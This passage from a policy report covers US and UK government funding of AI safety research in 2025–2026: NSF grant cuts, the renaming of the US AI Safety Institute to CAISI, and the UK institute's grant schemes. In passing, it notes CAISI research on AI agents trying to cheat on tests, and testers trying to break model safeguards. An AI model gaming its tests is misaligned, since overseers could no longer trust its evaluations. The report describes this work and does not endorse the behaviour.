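Without evidence about NSF's motive, the nonprofit would probably have to go to the Court of Federal Claims. Its best argument might be that the agreement didn't clearly let NSF end the award because of priorities it adopted later. Even if the court agreed, the nonprofit might not receive the full $300,000, because a research grant repays costs, and a nonprofit that has stopped the project and laid off its staff no longer has most of those costs. If the court found that NSF had the right to end the award, the nonprofit would get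 only the costs that any terminated grantee can claim.

A contested case like this could easily take more than a year, and the court would not make NSF pay for the research in the meantime. Keeping the team together would cost the nonprofit about $22,000 a month. It would need $44,000 to last two months, roughly as long as the first California researchers waited for their order, and nearly $90,000 to last four months, about as long as Harvard waited. If it couldn't raise the money, it would lose people, and damages paid a year or two later might not bring them back. The Ninth Circuit counted layoffs and abandoned projects as harms that money can't repair, but it did so for researchers who already had a strong First Amendment claim.

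A nonprofit paid through a university's grant would be in an even weaker position. It has no agreement with NSF, so the Court of Federal Claims might not hear its case, and under Christen's reasoning a district court couldn't hear an ordinary complaint about the termination either. It could perhaps bring a First Amendment claim, as the California researchers did even though they hadn't signed their grants. Otherwise it would have to rely on the university to sue, and a university negotiating with the administration over billions of dollars might choose not to sue over one subaward.

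## How did the supply of new grants change?

A funder can also withdraw support by making fewer new grants. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026. That was only 3% less than the year before, according to Physics Today (2026). Yet NSF had made only about 6,200 new awards by September 17, Quinn reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026). Agarwal put the 2021 to 2024 average at about 11,380 a year in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (2026), written for an association of research universities. Researchers who missed out had no grant agreement, so they had even weaker grounds to sue than terminated grantees.

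### How far the number fell

The decline began in fiscal 2025, when NSF made about 8,650 awards, the fewest since 1985, according to *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (Ross, 2026). Other counts for that year range from 8,377, which Monmouth University took from NSF's financial report, to about 8,800 in Briefly's *Science*, a summary of an analysis by the journal Science. These differences are too small to affect the trend.

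Fiscal 2026 started far more slowly. NSF had made only 2,179 awards by July 5, but it made roughly 4,000 more by mid-September. Ross's comparison in June with 1973, when the agency made about 1,700 awards in total, therefore proved too pessimistic. The new total of about 6,200 is nevertheless lower than that of any year from 1986 to 2025, and Scott Delaney of Grant Witness told Quinn that the agency was effectively done for the year.

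The low total seems to have matched NSF's own plans. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Nature report that the agency intended to make 46% fewer grants than its 2021 to 2024 average. The planned total works out to about 6,100 grants.

NSF had committed $2.2 billion for the year by July 5, compared with an average of $3.4 billion by that date from 2021 to 2024, and $6.3 billion by September 17, compared with $8.1 billion a year earlier. These figures don't support the claim, made in June by Republicans on the House science committee, that NSF's total funding for the year was "very commensurate" with earlier years. The claim would have been accurate for 2025, when NSF committed about as much money as in 2024 but made about 2,000 fewer awards.

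### Paying for grants in full

NSF managed that in 2025 largely by changing how it paid for multiyear grants. It can commit the whole sum from the first year's budget, or make a "continuing grant" and commit the money in yearly installments. According to the Science analysis, NSF cut the number of new continuing grants from 2,600 to 1,100. For some existing grants, it also committed later installments early, a practice known as forward funding.

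Suppose a program has $9 million a year and makes three-year grants that each cost $100,000 a year. If it pays in yearly installments, it can start 30 grants every year, because the new grants take $3 million and the second and third years of older ones take $6 million. If it switches to paying for new grants in full up front, each takes $300,000 from that year's budget. The program still owes $6 million on the older grants that year, so it can start only 10 new ones.

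| Year after the change | Owed on older grants | Left for new grants | New grants, paid in full | New grants without the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6 million | $3 million | 10 | 30 |
| Second | $3 million | $6 million | 20 | 30 |
| Third | None | $9 million | 30 | 30 |

The program spends $9 million every year and is back to 30 new grants by the third year, but it never makes up the 30 it skipped. If it also pays off the older grants in the first year, this uses the whole $9 million, and it can't start any new grants until the second year.

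NSF's graduate fellowships show the same effect. According to Grant Witness (2026), NSF committed $228 million and chose 2,036 new fellows in 2024, then committed $387 million and chose 1,500 in 2025. The commitment per new fellow rose from about $112,000 to $258,000, but payments to universities barely changed because students draw their stipends at the same rate either way.

The fellowship program recovered quickly. NSF chose a record 2,599 fellows in 2026, and Congress had provided $285 million. At the 2025 cost per fellow, that many would have required about $670 million, so NSF must have gone back to funding at least some of them in yearly installments.

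Forward funding can't explain the whole decline, because NSF was already paying for most of its grants upfront before 2025. Ross's dollar figures also show that NSF started less research that year. They include each grant's entire planned budget from the day NSF makes the award, so the timing of installments doesn't affect them. By that measure, new awards in 2025 were worth about $6 billion, over 25% less than in 2024.

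There is a reasonable case for the practice. An NSF employee told Science anonymously that the agency wanted fewer future obligations in case Trump's proposed budget cut went through. With fewer installments due, a smaller budget would disrupt fewer projects. Grant Witness, however, suspects that the administration wanted to cut the number of awards while appearing to spend the same amount.

Full funding protects a grantee from a later budget cut, but not from termination. In the example above, a grantee terminated after one year would lose the unspent $200,000 whether NSF had already set it aside (full funding) or had not yet committed it (installments).

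### The withheld $1 billion and the delays

In 2026 the White House also held back $1 billion of NSF's budget for a project called the Grand Research Challenges. According to Zhang, Nature gave this as the main reason for the fall in awards. NSF's commitments were $1.8 billion lower than the previous year's, and the $1 billion would account for more than half of that gap.

The $1 billion probably doesn't account for most of the missing awards. NSF made about 5,200 fewer new awards in 2025 than its earlier average. The awards it did make had an average planned budget of roughly $690,000, so $1 billion would have paid for about 1,400 awards of that size in full. A few very large awards raise that average, and $1 billion would have covered more awards if NSF had paid in installments, but other causes must have mattered too.

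The unspent money may still go to science, because NSF has two years to spend its 2026 budget and did not have to return the remainder to the Treasury that September. But it may go to topics the government chooses instead of the ordinary programs through which researchers would have competed for it.

Nature blamed delays in new grants on a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 and the White House's late release of NSF's budget. NSF also paused new awards in June 2026. Grant Witness (2026), which searched records back to 1960, counted this as the third pause since Trump returned to office that was unrelated to a shutdown or budget crisis.

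NSF has also lost about a third of its staff since January 2025, according to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026), an essay by a longtime advocate for the agency. One university told Agarwal that its successful proposals were waiting an average of 395 days. Staff cuts probably explain some of that wait, but they explain the low total less well, because the office that finalizes awards was still taking only ten days on average in spring 2026, and NSF made those 4,000 late awards with its reduced staff.

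A delayed grant can do as much damage as a canceled one. NSF told one researcher that it would fund two proposals in spring 2025, but the grants never came. The researcher had to let go of a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member, Agarwal reported.

### A hold on four universities

NSF can also stop new awards to a particular institution. On April 9, 2026, its award office placed a hold on new money for Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale, according to internal documents that Nature obtained. Researchers there could still draw on their existing grants. Expert reviewers and NSF leaders had already approved 33 proposals from the four universities and their collaborators, but these were stuck in the award office, where they had waited an average of 91 days.

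The four universities had received 13 new grants so far that fiscal year, compared with 218 in 2024. None of the researchers Nature contacted had known about the hold, so it would have been hard for them to challenge. Legal scholars said the hold might violate the September 2025 ruling in Harvard's favor, which also barred NSF from taking similar action against the university again. The White House denied acting against the four universities, and NSF declined to comment. On May 28 NSF removed the hold for Duke, Harvard and Yale.

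### Which fields lost most

The slowdown affected NSF's directorates unevenly, according to Agarwal's figures. The figures end on July 5, before the late surge, so the final losses were probably smaller.

| Directorate | New awards by July 5, 2026 | Average by that date, 2021 to 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM education | 45 | 500 | −91% |
| Social, behavioral and economic sciences | 38 | 357 | −89% |
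| Mathematical and physical sciences | 550 | 1,350 | −59% |
| Computing | 474 | 838 | −43% |
| All of NSF | 2,179 | 5,865 | −63% |

The two directorates with the most terminations in 2025 also had the steepest falls in new awards. Computing lost less than the others, and its share of new awards rose from 14% to 22%. The administration's interest in AI is a plausible reason, but the figures don't separate AI from other computing.

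NSF may lose its social science directorate. In April 2026, its leaders told staff that they would dissolve the directorate on the basis of the president's budget request, which Congress had not yet voted on, Scientific American reported. COSSA (2026) said the plan defied the report accompanying NSF's 2026 funding, in which Congress told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. But such reports generally don't have the force of law, and no statute requires NSF to have a social science directorate.

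In its 2026 budget request, NSF proposed raising the directorate's AI spending from $12.42 million to $15 million. This was only a plan, but it suggests that social scientists studying AI had a better chance of funding than those studying most other topics, such as voting. According to AIP, under the 2027 request NSF would move to other directorates the continuing social science grants that "align with administration priorities," such as those in behavioral and cognitive science.

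### The 2027 request

The president asked Congress for $3.96 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, a cut of nearly 55%. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports that the number of awards would fall from 7,400 in 2025 to 2,900, and the success rate from 19% to 8%. AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research* reports that grants would fall from 5,800 to 2,100, with a 7% success rate. AERA's figures may be lower because they cover only research grants, which NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* distinguishes from a wider category that also includes fellowships, equipment and conferences.

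NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI and quantum science as its two "Frontier Initiatives", but Harvard University notes that even the priority areas would get less money. The previous year's request would have kept AI funding level.

Congress rejected a 57% cut in January 2026 and may well reject this one. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own NSF bill in May, but Senate appropriators had not released theirs by late August, according to AIP. The stopgap bill of December 8 has no full-year budget for NSF.

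The number of new grants might not recover even if Congress gives NSF a generous budget. In its August calls for proposals, NSF planned to make over 30% fewer awards in astronomy, chemistry, mathematics and materials science, and 10% fewer in physics. It set these numbers without knowing what Congress would provide, although it noted that they could change.

### The new calls and the September statement

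NSF issued 12 funding calls on August 17, 2026, worth over $1.5 billion in total. They cover biology, engineering, the geosciences, mathematics and the physical sciences. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) also lists one from the computing directorate. The social sciences directorate, which normally funds more than 60% of social and psychological research in the US, has none, as McMurray (2026) pointed out.

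In its announcement, NSF encouraged researchers to request up to five years of support where the science justified it. That would help a group that needs time to build a research program. But if a five-year grant is paid in full up front, all of its cost comes out of one year's budget, so longer grants could further reduce the number of new ones.

On September 10 Brian Stone, who runs NSF while it has no director, published a statement of the agency's direction, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026). Stone promised a "portfolio approach" that would combine projects proposed by researchers with more prizes, milestone payments and goals set by NSF. The Grand Research Challenges belong to the second group. NSF would "specify the objective, never the method" and let individual reviewers rescue unusual proposals that a panel might reject.

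This statement offers an independent nonprofit more than the April 2025 statement on diversity did. Stone wants to use an initiative called X-Labs to fund organizations with full-time teams working on a defined problem, as many AI safety nonprofits already do. One X-Labs call from NSF is for AI in physical systems, which would include robots. But van Deelen (2026) reported that NSF had cut hundreds of program budgets by up to 30%, and that it would pay for X-Labs outside its normal grants. The usual grant rules might not apply, so a nonprofit would have to check how such an agreement could end.

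### Whether any call would fund AI safety

None of the 12 August calls lists AI safety as a topic. In its announcement, NSF favors projects that "harness artificial intelligence" to do new kinds of science, treating AI as a research tool rather than something that might go wrong. NSF's *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery (AI Datasets)* (2026), a separate call with a November deadline, also concerns AI as a tool. By October NSF had adopted the administration's new term and was promising to "harness super intelligence to accelerate discovery".

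AI Forge, a forum NSF is setting up with CAISI and the defense research agency DARPA, is closer to AI safety. A nonprofit will administer it, and it is meant to link AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. NSF says the goal is to advance AI capabilities for national security. Work on keeping models under control might fit, but applicants would probably have to explain its value for defense.

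The most promising routes are the general computing programs. The computing directorate's August call, Expeditions in Computing, is for ambitious research agendas that could "define the future of computing", which leaves room for a large safety project. NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Future Computing Research* covers several smaller programs, including one on algorithms and one on computer-controlled physical systems. A proposal on verifying the behavior of a self-driving car would easily fit the physical systems program. A study of whether language models deceive their users would be harder to place, and applicants would need to present it as basic computing research. They could probably still use the word "safety", as the Cornell researchers did in the abstract of their 2025 award.

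## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI?

In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center kept testing AI models for dangerous abilities on about the same small budget, but it stopped describing this work as safety and took on the job of promoting American AI. It lost more in 2026, when two directors left between April and July and the administration restricted what it could publish. Outside nonprofits had little money at stake because most worked with the institute unpaid.

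### The institute before the change

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, at the UK's AI Safety Summit (ANSI, 2023). Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, said in March 2024 that it would focus on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute evaluate their major models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to stop a release. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2024.

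NIST, the institute's parent agency, also invited outside organizations to join a consortium, in a 2023 notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*. More than 600 showed interest, and NIST chose about 200 (Crouse, *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, 2024). By May 2025 the consortium had more than 280 members, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*.

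NIST did not pay members. Each signed a cooperative research and development agreement, under which federal law lets a government laboratory share staff, equipment and other resources with its partner but not give it money. NIST expected members to contribute expertise, products, data or models. A nonprofit that joined therefore paid for its own staff time, and in return it could help write guidelines and get to know the officials and companies involved.

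The institute's position weakened soon after the change of administration. Kelly left in February 2025, and news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recent hires. This seriously threatened the institute, which was little more than a year old. At least some senior researchers stayed. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still head of AI safety in July 2026.

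In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised research agreement. NIST had removed AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills it wanted members to offer, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". So NIST had begun to drop the word "safety" about three months before the institute changed its name.

### What Lutnick dropped, kept and added

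Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new center on June 3, 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed on innovators "under the guise of national security". This was an odd criticism of an office that couldn't regulate anyone, especially since Lutnick then gave national security as the main reason for its tests.

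Much of the technical work continued. CAISI would stay within NIST, sign voluntary agreements with AI developers, write guidelines, and test models for abilities that could threaten national security. It would also keep working with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

Watermarking disappeared from the list of tasks, and the center was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A strict reading of "demonstrable" could exclude much of what AI safety nonprofits study. A tester can show today that a model helps someone write malicious code, but it is much harder to show that a future model would escape human control. The center does not seem to have read the word that strictly, since it later published research on how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) try to cheat on tests.

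Lutnick also told the center to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of US adversaries. Safety researchers worry about hidden behavior in models from any country. American systems were still subject to tests of their capabilities and vulnerabilities, but Lutnick did not mention covert behavior in them.

The new tasks mostly concerned trade and competition with other countries. The center would compare American and foreign AI, track the international race, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. It would also be the industry's main point of contact in the government. The same small office has to find faults in American companies' products and defend those companies against foreign regulators, and these two jobs can conflict.

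By March 2026 the center had shifted further toward promoting AI. In a presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: spreading AI through the US economy, winning acceptance for American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The presentation also covered the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025, under which NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

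| | Before June 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI, then CAISSI |
| Remit | Testing, guidelines, risk reduction, watermarking | National security testing, guidelines, competition with China, promotion of US AI |
| Money from Congress | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2024) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) |
| Staff and leadership | Small technical team, one director until February 2025 | Small technical team, acting director since July 2026 |
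| Published tests of models | American models, jointly with the UK institute | Chinese models |
| Companies with testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Consortium | More than 280 members | More than 290 members (March 2026) |

### Testing after the renaming

The center works with other agencies mainly through a task force it chairs, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security. In March 2026 the other members were the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War (formerly Defense), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The institute set up the task force in November 2024 with largely the same agencies. The task force continued after the renaming, though its membership doesn't seem to have grown much by March 2026.

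The center's access to companies' models grew. In May 2026 the center signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under such agreements, as described in the NIST presentation, testers get access to models before and after release, and companies waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards. The testers share the results with the company in confidence.

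The same month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the three agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer is an AI news publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that helped pay for NSF's safety program.

Transformer concluded in July that the center "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined". The center's researchers appear to have tested Anthropic's most advanced models days before the government forced the company to withdraw them in June, but the tests seem to have had little influence on that decision. Transformer also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in safety documents for their latest models, credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the US center reports its results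 to companies in confidence, but it suggests that the UK institute, which is much better funded, was also getting more done.

### Budget and legal status

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to members of Congress in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI's share was $10 million, or 18% of the AI money and about half a percent of NIST's budget. Transformer put the center's actual funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund.

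If Congress also allowed up to $10 million in 2024, the institute's funding did not change with its name. That is a small sum for the institute's work. The Associated Press put it at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, while Transformer, which counted the loan, said the UK institute had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

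No law establishes the center. The Commerce Department created it and was able to rename it by announcement, and a future secretary could presumably close it the same way. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032.

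Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year but withdrew it. According to Transformer, House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Even $20 million would only be permission to spend, since Congress decides each year how much an agency gets. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST.

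A law would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would do less to protect the center's choices from politics. NSF has had its own founding law since 1950, yet the administration still canceled its grants and withheld part of its budget.

### Two directors and a halt to publishing

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director, but the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. If that is right, a respected expert lost the job partly because of where he had worked, much as NSF grantees lost awards because of their universities.

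Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). But in a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors, though the letter also describes Fall's departure as a resignation (Khanna, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in November.

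Meanwhile, the White House was giving other agencies a larger role in testing. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order.

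The halt drew objections from both parties. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He supported a larger role for the NSA but argued that publishing findings helps outside researchers and warns American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Khanna complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to publish such findings where appropriate.

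The Associated Press went further on November 8, reporting in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models that the center published after the June order: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 (a joint assessment with the UK institute) and GLM-5.3. On November 24 the center also asked for comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help an AI system gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon.

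Before the renaming, the institute and its UK counterpart published joint tests of American models, but the model evaluations on NIST's list since then all seem to concern Chinese systems. The June halt may therefore have taken away less than the headlines suggested, because the public had already gone more than a year without a full report from the center on an American model. But the halt removed the prospect of such reports just as the center gained access to three more American companies.

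### Who the center answers to

The Associated Press also reported, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that officials at the center had recently been asked "to informally report to an office of the White House". A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In April, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

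The two accounts differ on how formal the arrangement was but agree on its direction. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings that embarrass the tech industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope was that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make such policy. Others argued that closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

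An office that the White House ignores has little effect even if it is independent, as the decision on Anthropic's models showed. But outsiders can judge CAISI's independence only by comparing its findings with what the government does, and they can't do that if its findings on American models stay secret.

### Did the renaming abandon safety?

Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School a month after the announcement, saw the new name as a real change of direction. He contrasted two visions of AI governance, one concerned with "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and the other with innovation, speed and competitiveness. In his view, Lutnick had chosen the second. The later focus areas and the halt to reports on models support this view, particularly on public accountability.

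On the other hand, the national security label may have protected the testing work. An administration that was cutting research over words like "bias" might well have closed an office with "safety" in its name. Instead, the center kept its budget and some of its leading researchers, signed agreements with more companies and won unanimous support in a Republican-majority House committee. Nobody can know what would have happened under the old name, but the center continued testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks, work that many AI safety researchers consider important.

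Treating model testing as a matter of national security helped protect it, but also made it natural for officials to classify some of it and give the NSA a leading role. The center's strengths were technical skill, good relations with companies and the freedom to publish, but the freedom to publish counts for little in a classified program. The renaming probably helped the testing survive while making it easier to hide the results.

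Neither view fits work on fairness and synthetic content very well. Those subjects were dropped from the center's stated mission in 2025, but NIST continued some related work elsewhere, including a program to evaluate deepfake detectors.

### What an outside nonprofit could lose

Money was the smallest part of the risk. Consortium members received none, and the one clear payment to an AI safety nonprofit, NIST's order for tests from SecureBio, equals about 3% of the center's annual appropriation. If NIST ordered everything its agreement with SecureBio allows, the orders would use almost a third of one year's appropriation, so the center could not support many such groups even under a friendly administration.

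Access was more valuable, and it largely continued. In March 2026 NIST listed the nonprofits METR, RAND, SecureBio and the Center for Strategic and International Studies among the groups with individual research or data agreements. The center later signed an agreement with OpenMined. These agreements give the center private tests and data from its partners, and let it share improved versions of the tests. A nonprofit with a test the government needs therefore has some bargaining power, which a grant applicant usually lacks.

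The loss of published data affects even groups with no agreement. A small nonprofit can't easily repeat a test that required early access to a company's model, so it relies on what the testers publish. If the NSA classifies the results, the nonprofit may not even learn which dangers the government has already checked for.

In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and said the group would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including use of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, MeriTalk reported. A member that wanted companies to deploy AI more slowly would have had to decide whether it could accept a scope that included adoption.

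Members also accepted limits on what they could say. The amended agreement gives them a short approved statement about their part in the consortium, and NIST warns in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it "will take appropriate action" if they go beyond it. They may repost news about NIST's AI work only if it originally came from NIST. They must also send NIST drafts of outside articles, such as op-eds, for clearance. This presumably covers only articles about the consortium, but NIST does not say so, and a nonprofit that comments on AI policy would want that limit in writing before signing.

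In July 2026 NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that members had been getting little from it before then. NIST planned six areas of work, including a revived group on chemical and biological security, which would suit an organization like SecureBio. Others cover methods for evaluating AI, templates for documenting it, and errors and leaks in language models that intelligence analysts use. None of the six is specifically about keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

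## What changed when the UK institute swapped "safety" for "security"?

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, nearly four months before the US renamed its own. The institute gained a team on crime and closer ties to defense, and it later ran a much larger grant scheme for research on keeping AI under human control. However, a planned second phase of grants for research on AI's wider effects on society seems never to have opened. The government has set out the institute's budget to 2030, but it can end an individual grant with six weeks' notice without giving a reason.

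### What ministers announced

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The institute would also assess advanced models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Yet the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

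The new team and the new emphasis on defense are changes, so it can't be literally true that nothing changed. Whether the institute gave anything up is harder to answer. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, a trade press report, took the announcement to mean that the institute would drop an existing focus on bias and free speech.

Kyle (2025) gave a different account in a February 24 letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of the department were already dealing with bias, for example through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament the same day, described the new name as a better reflection of priorities the team had "always focussed on". On this account, the institute had no bias program to lose. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, also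 said it had focused on security from the start.

Kyle's letter contained some reassurance for AI safety researchers. He cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that the country must not ignore these risks. He had also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

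### Grants before and after the new name

The institute's grants test Kyle's claim better than his speeches do. Before the renaming, it had opened one scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, for research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals and banks. The government earmarked £8.5 million for the scheme and put £4 million into the first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The first awards were to last 12 months, and the institute planned "more substantial awards" in future rounds, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*.

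| Scheme | Opened | Money | Partners | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | £8.5 million earmarked, £4 million in the first phase | Two UK public research funders | 20 projects, mostly at universities |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | None named | Open to universities and nonprofits |
| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | Other governments, AI companies and philanthropic funders | 60 projects in eight countries |

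The institute announced the first 20 systemic grants under its new name. It had received more than 300 applications, and each winner got up to £200,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The topics were broad. One project at Queen Mary University of London looked at what workers and workplaces could do about AI risks, and another, led from the University of Southampton, studied how AI systems can use a photograph to work out where someone is.

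At least two of the 20 grants dealt with false information. The Alan Turing Institute, a charity that serves as the UK's national institute for AI, received one to study how AI-enabled disinformation could cause public disorder during a security incident. The University of Oxford led the other with McGill University and Mila, the Quebec AI institute. NSF was cancelling grants on this subject in the same year. The AI Security Institute had promised not to focus on free speech, but it evidently didn't think this ruled out funding work on misinformation.

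These awards are imperfect evidence about the new remit because researchers had applied for them under the old one. None of the project titles mentions bias or discrimination, which fits Kyle's claim that such work was never central.

The Turing Institute and Mila are the clearest examples of nonprofits among the recipients. Most of the others are universities, and the rest are a few companies and the research center of the UK's workplace safety regulator. No recipient is an independent nonprofit that works mainly on AI safety.

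The second phase seems to have disappeared. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) included a question on how winners could get phase 2 funding. By August 2025 the institute was encouraging unsuccessful phase 1 applicants to try the Alignment Project, which covers a different subject. Twenty grants of £200,000 would have used the whole £4 million for the first phase, leaving £4.5 million of the earmarked money. Some of that may have gone to the institute's later schemes.

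### The Challenge Fund

The institute opened its Challenge Fund on March 5, 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming. The UK government described it as a £5 million program for areas "critical to the UK's national security". The institute wanted research on stopping people from misusing AI and bypassing its safeguards. Despite the new language, it also wanted research on failures in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, which the systemic grants had already covered.

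Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply until August 1, but the government's notice on Contracts Finder (2025) lists the fund as unsuitable for voluntary and community organizations. This may be a clerical error, since the notice also gives the same day as the start and end date, but it could have put off a charity that saw only the notice. At the maximum grant of £200,000, the fund could pay for 25 projects. The institute doesn't seem to have publicized the winners, though it did for its other two schemes.

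### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the largest of the three schemes, the Alignment Project, on July 30, 2025, five months after it dropped "safety" from its name. The project had over £15 million for grants of up to £1 million, as well as up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon. It funds alignment, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend, and is the closest of the three schemes to what AI safety researchers usually mean by "safety". In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Kyle presented alignment as part of "safeguarding our national security".

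Researchers at 466 institutions sent more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 awards in February 2026, a success rate of about 7%. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages about £450,000 per project, more than twice the maximum under the earlier schemes.

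One recipient is LawZero, a nonprofit developing an AI system meant to judge hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own. Its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the project's advisory board. The institute had said it would take conflicts of interest into account, and it gave the funding decisions to a separate selection board. LawZero's money may not have come from the UK government at all, because several funders share the awards and each can set its own terms.

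The institute then dropped its plan for another round. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave applicants the same date. According to its *The Alignment Project*, the institute is now "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expects to run "further academic grant programs". If it means "academic" strictly, independent nonprofits may not be eligible.

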